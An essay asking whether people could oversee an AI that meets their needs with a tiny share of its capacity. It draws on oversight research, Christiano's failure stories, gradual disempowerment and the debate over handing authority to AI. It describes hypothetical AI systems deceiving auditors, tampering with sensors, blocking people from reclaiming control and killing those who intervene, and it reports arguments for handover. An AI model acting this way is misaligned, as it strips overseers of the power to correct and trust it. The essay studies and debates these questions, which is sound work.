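# Can people oversee an AI that meets their needs with a tiny share of its effort?

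## What is being asked, and what oversight needs

Suppose an artificial intelligence (AI) keeps everyone on Earth fed, healthy and in good company, and needs only a millionth of its capacity to do it. People see that millionth in their daily lives. They don't see the rest, which goes to other things, perhaps scientific research or projects that humans have no word for. People disagree about whether an AI would keep serving them on these terms. But if it did, could they still find out what the rest of its capacity was for, decide whether they approved, and change it if they did not?

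These are questions about human oversight, the practice by which people watch over an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Most research on the subject concerns one tool in one workplace, such as a program that reads medical scans and the radiologist who checks it. In the case of the millionth, the part of the system that people deal with works well, and the difficulty is overseeing the remainder, which is all the effort and resources that the AI uses for anything other than meeting human needs. Oversight of the remainder is meaningful if people can notice what the AI does, can judge it, want to do so, and have the power to change it. A society could meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, its people might want to oversee the AI and understand what it does, but have no power to change it.

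### How small the share could be

Physics allows shares far smaller than a millionth. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, counting all fuel and electricity, while the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Humanity therefore uses the equivalent of about one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output. If everyone used a hundred times more energy than now, the share would still be only about one part in two hundred billion. A tiny share can also be generous, since a millionth of the Sun's output, divided among eight billion people, would give each person more than 45 gigawatts.

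The same arithmetic shows how large an AI would have to be. A budget a million times humanity's present consumption is 2 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI with that much energy would need a great deal of industry in space. The same ratio in computing could come sooner, because growing wheat and heating houses take a lot of energy but little computing. Conversation does take computing, but not much. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its computing to serve around a billion people. That is about one watt per user, compared with the roughly 2,400 watts the average person uses for everything.

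AI companies today use far more than a millionth of their computing power to serve customers, though much of it goes to other work. Epoch AI put the 2025 spending of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on answering customers, which gives customers about 40%. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and, by estimate, less than a third to serving customers. At OpenAI, the customers' share rose. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put it at $1.8 billion out of $5.8 billion in 2024, a little under a third, and by 2025 it was about half. These figures come from different methods and cover only two periods for each company, so they are weak evidence of a trend,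 but they don't suggest that the customers' share is falling steadily towards zero.

Research at an AI company is also an imperfect stand-in for the remainder. The company does much of it to sell better models later, so some of it meets human needs after a delay. Work for customers can also help develop models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their computing, and one of their categories is computing that serves customers and also produces data the company later uses for training.

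Customers learn almost nothing about how an AI company divides its computing by using its products. Someone who asks Claude for a recipe could get the same recipe whether a third of the company's computers were answering questions or a tenth. What outsiders know about the split comes from a share offering, leaks to the press and what companies volunteer. In September 2026, Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs, and proposed that labs report, among other things, how they divide their computing.

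### Needs that have a ceiling

The share can become tiny because many human needs are satiable, meaning that beyond a certain level, more resources bring no further benefit. A person who has eaten enough gains nothing from a second dinner. Let *c* be the capacity needed to meet one person's satiable needs in full, *N* the number of people and *K* the AI's total capacity. The share that people receive is *Nc/K*. If *N* and *c* stay constant while *K* grows, the share falls towards zero. Nineteen doublings of *K* take it from one half to about one millionth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, nineteen doublings would take less than ten years.

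The users' share of OpenAI's computing rose over that period, so use must have grown even faster than capacity. Either the limit on what people want from an AI is far above the present supply, or some of what they want has no limit. The wish to own more than the neighbours plainly has none, since no supply could satisfy it for everybody at once. A growing population would also increase the computing needed. The case where a millionth of the AI's effort meets people's needs therefore assumes that most of those needs can be fully met and that the number of people does not grow to match the supply.

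### Working for someone who cannot see the work

Economists describe what can go wrong when one party works for another in terms of a principal, who wants the work done, and an agent, who does it and usually knows more about it. When a car owner (the principal) hires a mechanic (the agent), the owner can see that the car starts, but only the mechanic knows whether the old part was really worn out and whether the job took two hours or the five on the bill. This gap in knowledge is called an information asymmetry. It does harm mainly when the two sides want different things, so the owner can probably tolerate it if the mechanic is a devoted brother.

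People in the AI's care are principals with a very wide gap between what the AI does and what they check. They check the millionth of its effort that serves them every day, by living on it, and they check nothing else. They differ from the mechanic's customer in one respect. The car owner pays for every hour on the bill, so every hour is the owner's business, but it is much less clear that a well-fed population is the principal for the rest of the AI's effort. Perhaps the AI works for them only when it cooks and heals, and the rest is its own business or that of whoever owns it. Even then, the rest could matter a great deal to them, as a neighbour's store of dynamite matters to people who have no claim on it.

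### What an overseer needs

In research on ordinary workplaces, Sterz and colleagues (2024) argued that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if four conditions hold, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) restate in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Overseers need *causal power*, the means to intervene. They need *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it. They need *self-control*, meaning control over their own actions, which rules out someone exhausted or drunk. They also need *fitting intentions*, the motivation to do the job properly. Because all four conditions are necessary, an informed, sober and conscientious overseer who cannot stop the system is ineffective on this account.

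Two of the conditions directly match parts of meaningful oversight. Causal power is the power to change things, and fitting intentions include the wish to look. Epistemic access covers both noticing and judging, which are easy to confuse when the task is small. Self-control is not listed separately among the four abilities because losing it impairs whichever of them a person is trying to use. It becomes a concern when the AI that people are supposed to judge also advises and comforts them.

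These conditions can be hard to meet even when overseers know the subject and have the right answers in front of them. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked test answers that an OpenAI model had graded. The participants had two exercises with 41 answers each, a printed sample solution, and 20 minutes, which leaves under fifteen seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer idea of their own role, more insight into how the AI reached its decisions, and a sense of contributing something. The workshops were about interface design and did not measure how fast motivation decays.

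*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Somebody has to hold the job, have training for it, monitor the system and intervene when necessary. By this definition, a contented population does not oversee an AI merely by being present. But people can divide the job. In a hospital, a senior radiologist may correct a single report while a safety officer watches for a slow decline in accuracy over many reports. Similarly, overseeing the rest of the AI's effort would not require every citizen to understand it. A few hundred inspectors might be enough if everyone else had good reason to trust them and could replace them.

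Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The inspectors could end up in that position. The phrase "for a specific task" also points to a difference between workplace oversight and the case of the millionth. Feeding people is a task, and people can say when the AI has done it badly. But they never set the remainder as a task, so they have no specification to check it against.

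### Detecting and evaluating

Detecting means noticing that the AI is doing something, while evaluating means judging whether what it does is good. Suppose the AI covers much of the planet Mercury with machinery. Astronomers could detect this because that much machinery would change how the planet reflects light and gives off heat. Finding out what the machinery computes would be much harder. Judging whether the computation is worth doing is a different sort of problem, which better telescopes would not help solve.

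People can also judge some things an AI might do without being able to tell whether it is doing them. Most people could say at once what they think of an AI that ran simulations of suffering minds, but they would have no idea whether an AI was running one.

Anthropic's figures give a modest present-day example. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, and that research driven by AI itself took about 12%. A reader can detect the share from these figures, but to judge whether 6% is enough, the reader needs a view of how dangerous the models are and what the safety researchers would do with more. Unlike the graders in the workshops, the reader has no sample solution to compare against. The reader also needs to know what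 the company counts as safety work, which is itself a judgement. Dean and Larsen meet the same difficulty when they ask companies to separate research that makes models more capable from research that does not, and they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give.

### How cheap service might weaken oversight

People may learn little from an AI's good service about what it does with the rest of its effort. A good dinner is evidence that the AI can cook and that, for now, it chooses to. But if making dinner takes almost no effort, an AI with almost any other aims could do it too, so the dinner does little to narrow down the AI's aims. How much it narrows them down depends on what else people know, and can be worked out formally. This is a problem of noticing and judging, and even intensely curious people would face it.

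Being served by an AI may also make people less inclined to check on it. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety about how outsiders might detect an AI that had slipped out of human control. They report that as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. This finding rests on expert judgement and a reading of the literature, without a measured rate of decline, and it concerns people whose work is supposed to include checking. People at home, who have no such duty, might become less careful sooner. They might also check more, since people whose needs are met would have a lot of free time to ask questions.

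Finally, people may lack leverage. Leverage depends on what the provider needs from them, not on the share of effort they receive. By the figures Epoch AI used, Anthropic took in about $4.5 billion from customers in 2025 and had total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Customers were paying for nearly half of everything, including research they never saw, and if many of them had left, both the research and the service would have suffered. In the case of the millionth, the AI may need nothing from the people it feeds. Refusing its food would then leave the rest of its work unaffected, so they would need another source of leverage, such as legal ownership or physical control of the machines. People who could switch the AI off would have leverage even if they received a twenty-trillionth of its effort.

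One view is that people gradually lose control of an AI that serves them well with a tiny share of its effort, and that this loss is serious however good the service is. The opposing view is that good service is what matters, and that people whose lives go well lose nothing important by not directing the rest of the AI's effort.

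## The view that people who are well served lose control

The worry that people who are well cared for can lose control is much older than AI. In *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a despotism that hurts nobody. Its subjects are equal and alike, keep to their families and friends, and spend their days on small pleasures. A power that is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" takes sole charge of their comforts. It resembles a parent's authority, except that it keeps its subjects children for life instead of preparing them for adulthood. It seldom forces them to do anything, but it surrounds them with small, complicated rules until they stop trying to get past them. They may still hold elections, but Tocqueville doubted that elections would help much, because people who have given up running their own affairs are unlikely to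 choose good rulers.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill went further and supposed a ruler with no faults, who could even see everything that went on in the country. In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he disputed the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He argued that few people will work hard at a question when their answer changes nothing, or train for a job that nobody will let them do. Some scholars might go on thinking about politics in the abstract, but most people would stop learning about it and in time stop caring. They would put up with bad government as they put up with bad weather. Mill thought that in a civilised country a good despot did more harm in this way than a bad one, because mild rule relaxes people more, and he gave the example of Augustus, whose rule he said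 had prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

If Mill is right, power is the first part of meaningful oversight that people lose. They then lose the wish to look, because looking no longer leads to anything, and their judgement fades from lack of practice. This can happen without anyone deceiving them or meaning them harm. But Mill's despot runs the people's own affairs, including their courts, taxes and wars, and an AI that feeds and heals people need not do that. People could still run their schools and towns, which would keep them in practice at judging public matters. That practice would keep them in the habit of asking questions, though it might not help them much with machinery on Mercury.

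Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, extends the argument to an AI that does act in people's best interests. Once its decisions are reliably better than theirs, anyone who insists on deciding alone gets a worse result. So people hand over more decisions, their skills decline, and they have even more reason to hand over the next one. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them well. The comparison leaves out the court's power to dismiss a guardian. If all of humanity were under the AI's care, no human court would be outside the arrangement.

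### When every measure looks good

Tocqueville and Mill were thinking of rulers who really did provide what people needed. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered AI systems that provide whatever people can measure. Reported crime and reported life satisfaction, for example, are easier to measure than actual crime and a good life. AI trained by trial and error gets better at producing the measured thing, and at some point this no longer gives people what they wanted. Police systems could lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice such tricks and improve the measures, but eventually this work becomes too complicated for them and they pass it to AI as well. The appearance of prosperity is also easy to measure, so prosperity stops being good evidence that things are going well. Christiano expected well-informed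 people to disagree sincerely about whether anything was wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a time.

He worked out a longer version in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). "Outer alignment" is the problem of training an AI towards a goal that people would want it to reach. The story begins with a boom, in which AI systems run factories and warehouses, design robots and invest money. At first, people can see what is being built and understand why. Then the pace increases, and nobody can tell why one factory design is better than another or whether an argument for an investment is sound. Since people can no longer evaluate the work, they rely on results they can still evaluate, such as payments to shareholders, rising bank balances and cities that survive in war games.

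Next, some deceptions go undetected for a while. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages coming out of it so that all seems well. People discover each deception and respond sensibly, with penalties for any fraud that comes to light later, more cameras, and audits of the auditors. These repairs work, but they add machinery that people understand less well than what they had before.

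By now the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and new industrial regions, several steps removed from any human use, are growing where few people ever lived. People can clearly see this remainder of the AI's effort, but they don't know what it is for. They could still shut it down, though a country that did so alone would fall behind its rivals militarily. They also have little reason to, because they are getting beautiful new homes and excellent products, and nobody can point to any harm.

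For a time, watchdogs explain to the public why some development is dangerous, and the public acts on the warnings. Later, people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones. Some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be more suspicious, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person could follow. Inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components they do not understand. Now that evaluation has failed for the warnings too, people grow numb to them and lose much of their wish to look. Detection fails for good only at the very end, when machines tamper with the sensors, replace the incoming data with pictures of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

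In this story people put most of their effort into detection, the ability they keep longest, and lose evaluation near the beginning. The order matters because better detection depends on evaluation: somebody has to think of a new way things could go wrong before anyone can build a sensor for it. By the end, people think far too slowly compared with the machines.

Christiano wrote that his story, which he did not offer as a forecast, made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He thought slower progress would make the story much less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems. The violent ending depends on the AI systems' goals, and in the case where they spend a millionth of their effort on people's needs, they go on feeding everyone. The earlier steps need only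 a fast-growing industry that people judge by its results.

He also doubted that people could take back the work once they had delegated enough of it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people handing their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees. They would have no other way to get it done, and the system could stop them from taking it back if it chose to. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI, would oppose going back. People might not know that they had reached this point. In *What failure looks like*, military leaders discover it when they give an order and nothing happens.

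### When nobody needs people's help

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone deceiving them or planning it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because of deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting, but mainly because these institutions have always needed people. Rulers who need soldiers, taxpayers and clerks have a reason to educate them and to avoid enraging them, even if the rulers care nothing for them. This need protects citizens even when they are ignorant, bored or badly organised. If AI does the soldiers' and clerks' work and generates the tax revenue, citizens lose that protection and depend entirely on deliberate oversight.

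Companies that keep people checking every decision lose ground to companies that don't. Workers gain nothing by striking if AI can replace them, and once they lose their wages, they have less to spend. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that this loss of control could start with teams of people and AI that outcompete people working without AI, even as the teams' work drifts away from human values.

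Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas used to spread only through people, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with their community. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such an idea spreading. Kulveit and colleagues think human culture could still thrive. They compare its possible future to the present situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever, with better tools and wider audiences, but have little influence over the states they live in.

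For states, the nearest existing example that proponents of this view give is a country that lives on oil and needs little from its citizens. AI could also replace police and soldiers, including those who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these institutions to weaken one another rather than keep one another in check, because people who use a healthy institution to repair a failing one put more strain on the healthy one. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies. People have their income back, but they now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If they then worry about AI propaganda and ask the government to regulate it, the government gains a say over what they hear, including what they hear about the government. Giving voters more direct control could protect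 them, but it would also give more control to whoever shapes voters' opinions. Companies that profit from automation can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising for more of it, as tobacco companies once did for smoking.

The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, or *relative disempowerment*, in which they stay rich but lose their influence. The relative kind closely resembles the case of an AI that meets people's needs with a tiny share of its effort. Almost all economic activity might go into computing infrastructure and calculations that people neither understand nor care about, while growth figures look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources to their own ends.

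### Objections and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique he calls rough, Tom Davidson (2025) finds the argument convincing only if the AI is misaligned, meaning its aims differ from those of the people it works for, or if a few people end up with all the power. The second outcome is bad but is not the disempowerment of humanity. He points out that people who earn no wages can still own companies. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if AIs earn wages, people can tax them at more than 50%.

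Kulveit replied under the post that property and taxation both depend on a state to enforce them, so people would be relying more heavily on the state just as it came to need them less. He added that people may not control income collected in their name. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings, but the present king has almost none of the say those kings had over the money. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but people who live on dividends, unlike workers, cannot fall back on earning a living if they lose what they own. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a formal analysis of whether people stay safe once AI no longer needs them, supports Kulveit by concluding that binding institutions only move the problem to whoever enforces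 the rules.

They also disagreed about culture. Davidson argued that people with money decide which films and ideas succeed, and that others will copy those who flourish rather than those whom AI has hooked on something harmful. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what customers want. He said that Elon Musk's opinions, for example, are influenced by anonymous social media accounts whose owners have less than a ten-millionth of his wealth. Another commenter argued that a small share could be enough because people have limited attention. Even if groups on their side paid for only 1% of the AI systems making content, that 1% might produce as much engaging material as anyone could take in. This is plausible, and it would prevent one side from drowning out the other, but it would not help people tell which side was right, which was the difficulty with the auditors in Christiano's story.

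Davidson's objection is hardest to answer for the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If truthful AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose control, why would they keep competing until they lost it? Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. Kulveit replied that the head of a large institution often serves it more than controls it, and that an AI loyal to the institution could leave its head approving decisions as a formality. He compared this to Britain, where officials do many things in the king's name. A commenter objected that kings had not lost their power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed. But both kings lost even though they saw the threat, understood it and wanted very much to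 stop it.

Davidson's objection concedes much of this view as it applies to most people. If a few dozen people keep control of the AI, they can perhaps find out what the rest of its effort is for and change it. Everyone else is well fed and has no say, as Tocqueville described, with human beings in charge.

Davidson also expects that a slow loss of control would give people time to study the problem and respond, with AI to help them. That depends on people still being able to recognise the problem. In the most persuasive opposing case he could construct, people no longer see a problem, even though they have to use AI systems that give them a tiny bit of value and put more than 99% of their effort into what the AI wants. Many say that it isn't for them to judge how an AI spends its time, and they take warnings as personal attacks. Davidson called this scenario coherent and more convincing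 than he had expected, though he still thought changes on such a scale were unlikely.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a public that hardly reacts. They include feedback that worsens the loss of control but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protest movements and political conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than those workers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a uniform global outcome less likely.

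This is a fair criticism of the path to disempowerment, because a society would probably go through job losses before it reached universal comfort, and people might use that period to secure lasting rights over the AI. The criticism is weaker once everyone is comfortable. The resistance Jedlička describes comes from people who have lost work, status or autonomy, and he says that redistribution and protected roles could keep hostile movements from forming. An AI that provides for everyone would be a form of redistribution that removes the material grievances and leaves only the loss of autonomy, which people may feel less keenly than hunger.

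A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disputed the claim that technical plans would not be enough to solve the problem, and pointed to corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it. Even with a corrigible AI, people would need to know what to correct and want to correct it.

### Which claims can be tested

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Some of the claims behind this view can already be tested. If rulers listen less to citizens whose taxes they don't need, the history of oil states should show it. If people who have no part in decisions stop learning about them, researchers could follow what people know before and after they gain or lose a vote. To test Christiano's worry about warnings, researchers could plant real faults in some automated systems, have AI auditors write equally alarming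 reports about faulty and sound systems, and count how often people can tell which systems are faulty. Jedlička also disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether resistance to AI grows as people come to depend on it, and whether that resistance changes what companies and governments do. Researchers could observe both.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, how much popular content it creates and how complex legislation has become. Most of these measures show how much AI does rather than how much control people have lost. A parliament could let AI draft every bill and still reject any that voters disliked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which more automation alone does not meet. People must have lost the practical ability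 to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it.

One measure on Kulveit and colleagues' list, how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, comes close to that standard. When a court, regulator or legislature orders a change to an AI system, researchers could record how often the change is made, how long it takes and what it costs. A falling success rate as automation spread would be good evidence for the view, which would look much weaker if the rate held steady for many years.

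No measurement of this kind could show in advance that a loss of control was permanent. The direct way to find out is to try to take control back. A society could do this early and on a small scale by switching off parts of the system, seeing what breaks, and checking that the parts stay off.

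## The view that good service is what counts

Tocqueville's subjects are safe, comfortable and free of worry, so anyone who pities them has to explain what they are missing, which may be very little. The essayist Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended a view of this kind in "Against Against Handover" in October 2026. A handover is a deliberate decision to give AI lasting authority to run society. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates this idea from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if human interests suffer. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think aligned AI in control might serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

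The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo opposes this view but kept hearing it after she moved to San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once AI far surpassed humans, and that it was better than everyone dying. According to Parekh, she guesses that 30 to 40% of AI safety people outside the companies hold some version of the view, and a larger share of core staff inside them. This is her impression after three weeks in the city, not a survey result.

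Resignation like that man's differs from Alexander's approval. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covered a Harvard lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will come to direct society, and that people share it because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. He urged his listeners to reject the idea. Ball published the text as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and noted that he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

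### From good service to handover

Alexander's case begins with the state as a provider of services, much as the legal philosopher Joseph Raz treated authority as a service to the people under it. A government keeps the streets safe, settles disputes and looks after the sick. People have let machines take over many other services, and few of them miss the lift operator. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

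1. What makes a government worth obeying is the service it provides.
2. If a machine provides a service better than people do, people may let the machine provide it.
3. A fully aligned AI, far more capable than any human, would govern better than human officials, and would also be better at deciding what needs doing.
4. People have satisfied themselves that a particular AI is fully aligned.
5. So people may leave that AI to run things.

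Alexander largely accepts the last step. In a passage that Teslo quotes, he suggests asking the AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, and says he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". The words "for itself" cover the effort that the AI does not spend on people. Nobody would give the AI a purpose for that effort or be responsible for checking what it did with it.

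Several founders of AI companies get their picture of such a world from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AIs called Minds run a civilisation without scarcity and people live well in their care. In *Excession* (1996), the Minds amuse themselves by exploring invented universes with their own physical laws. This is a pleasant picture of what AIs might do with the effort they don't spend on people, and readers can enjoy it because the novelist tells them what the Minds are doing. Someone living on one of the Minds' ships would have only a Mind's own account to rely on.

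### Five arrangements

Alexander distinguishes five arrangements, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh places them on a slider that starts with humans in charge. The names recall familiar forms of rule, which would leave people with very different amounts of oversight.

The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of Kemalism, the secular, nationalist programme of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. It generally left government to civilians, but it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. If an AI behaved like that army, people would make nearly all decisions themselves and could keep judging public affairs, but they would lose the final say. They would also have to guess what the AI would tolerate, as Turkish politicians had to with the army.

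People could design the office of an AI president with a fixed term, a legislature that controlled the budget and courts that could overrule it. They would then keep a good deal of power, though they might find it hard to judge the AI's reasons. Without those limits, the AI would be a president in name only. In a parliament of several AIs, the members could expose one another's mistakes and people could follow the debate. That helps only if the members differ enough to catch different mistakes, and five hundred copies of one model would probably miss the same ones.

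In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and does little else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a separate proposal, would give this role to a superhuman AI whose only job is to keep world peace. It aims to prevent catastrophes without permanently locking in bad values or a bad system of government. People would still have plenty to decide, but an AI that can keep the peace among armed states has to be stronger than all of them, so nobody could force it to stick to its job.

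Teslo thinks Alexander prefers the last arrangement, God, which leaves people only the power the AI chooses to give them. The other four limit what an AI may do to people, but they need not limit what it does with the rest of its effort. For example, a watchman that never interfered with anyone's life could still cover Mercury with machinery.

Teslo complains that concrete accounts of a handover are hard to find. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete. For oversight, the most important details in any such plan are who may take the authority back, how they would do it, and whether they still could after fifty years without trying.

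### What would satisfy people that the AI is aligned?

Alexander's argument depends on people having determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could ever determine that. The condition is demanding because people would need everything that meaningful oversight involves, including the power to say no, before the handover. The people in Christiano's story who could no longer tell a sound factory from a fraudulent one might well feel satisfied, but their satisfaction would not show that the AI was aligned.

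Supporters of giving AI more authority often point to self-driving cars. Statistics can settle whether these are safer than human drivers, because cars make millions of trips and everyone agrees on what a crash is. Suppose each trip has the same small chance *p* of a serious failure. The chance of *n* trips without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after three million trips without a serious failure, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a million.

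A handover happens once, and people disagree about what would count as its failure. They could let an AI govern a hundred towns for ten years and learn a lot about how it handles refuse collection and courts. But people could still remove the AI throughout the trial, which gives even a badly aligned one a reason to behave well. That reason disappears at the handover. The evidence from the trial would also have to apply to whatever the AI later turned itself into or built to replace itself.

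Technical inspection of the AI might fill some of this gap, but AI companies currently promise much less than full alignment. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's share offering that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list whatever could go wrong in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to do this. Still, the warning falls far short of the certificate that Alexander's fourth premise requires.

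It also matters who "we" are. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises another of Alexander's positions, that a "plan C" should be kept open. Under this plan, the more careful companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin finds this functionally the same as openly racing for dominance, since both plans rest on the belief that the right people are ahead. Plan C is not a plan for handover, but if it led to one, a few companies would decide whether the AI was aligned, and how long they had to decide would depend on how quickly their competitors were catching up.

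How sure people need to be that an AI is aligned before they hand over control depends on what they expect if they don't. Give life under an aligned AI ruler a value of 1 and life under a misaligned one a value of 0. Let *q* be the probability that an AI which has passed every available test is aligned, and let *v* be the expected value of trying to keep control, allowing for the chance of failure. Handover has an expected value of *q*, so it is the better choice when *q* is greater than *v*. Someone who puts *v* at 0.9 should want to be more than 90% sure of the AI. The man Teslo met, who thought the likely alternative was that everyone might die, might put *v* at 0.2 and accept an AI that he was only 30% sure of. People who seem to disagree about how well AI would govern may therefore actually disagree about how long humans could stay in control. Someone who values self-government more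 than any service puts *v* above 1, so no proof of alignment would be enough for them.

### Teslo and Zhou reply

Teslo objects that people under such a regime would be the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She cannot see what democracy would mean in such a civilisation, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the regime. She also doubts that people would have satisfying ways to be useful to one another.

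Adding a referendum to Alexander's argument could answer part of this objection. But unlike other votes, a vote for a permanent handover would bind its opponents and everyone born later, with no later election to reverse it. Supporters of a handover would probably lose such a vote today. Koenfucius (2026), in *Rule by AI*, mentions a poll in which a large majority turned down a carefree life as the well-kept pets of AI, but gives no figures, and the word "pets" encourages people to say no.

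Jack Despain Zhou, who blogs as Tracing Woodgrains, refuses consent outright and argues in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) that Alexander's fourth premise can never be true. Zhou sees a person, a group or an AI as a coalition of wills that struggle for control. No complex intelligence is therefore perfectly aligned even with itself, and there is no single human will for an AI to match. Zhou argues that any permanent settlement among these wills has permanent losers, who are right to reject it, and concludes that nothing can be trusted with authority over all of them.

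Zhou's argument also applies to human governments, which don't match a single human will either, and people put up with them. Those governments are bearable partly because the losers can win next time, and a permanent handover to AI removes that possibility. So the argument is strongest against permanence, and much of it wouldn't apply to an AI president who had to stand for re-election.

His point about divided wills also applies to the remainder. People largely agree that they want food and medicine, so it is fairly clear what an aligned AI would do about hunger. But they have no shared view, and mostly no view at all, about what an AI should compute on Mercury. An AI could be aligned with everything people want and still have almost nothing to guide the rest of its effort, except perhaps a duty to do no harm and to ask.

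Zhou half-hopes that if powerful men try to hand humanity's future to a machine, the machine will remember what people wrote and hand that future back. This is a serious idea, because if most people want to govern themselves, an AI fully aligned with them would presumably let them, and so might give back the control it was given. But people would find out whether the AI was like that only after giving it the power to refuse.

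### The dispute among company leaders

The argument reached the heads of AI companies on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. On this view, once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it is unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, to insist on keeping humans in charge. She also reported that an old company slide, revealed in litigation, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

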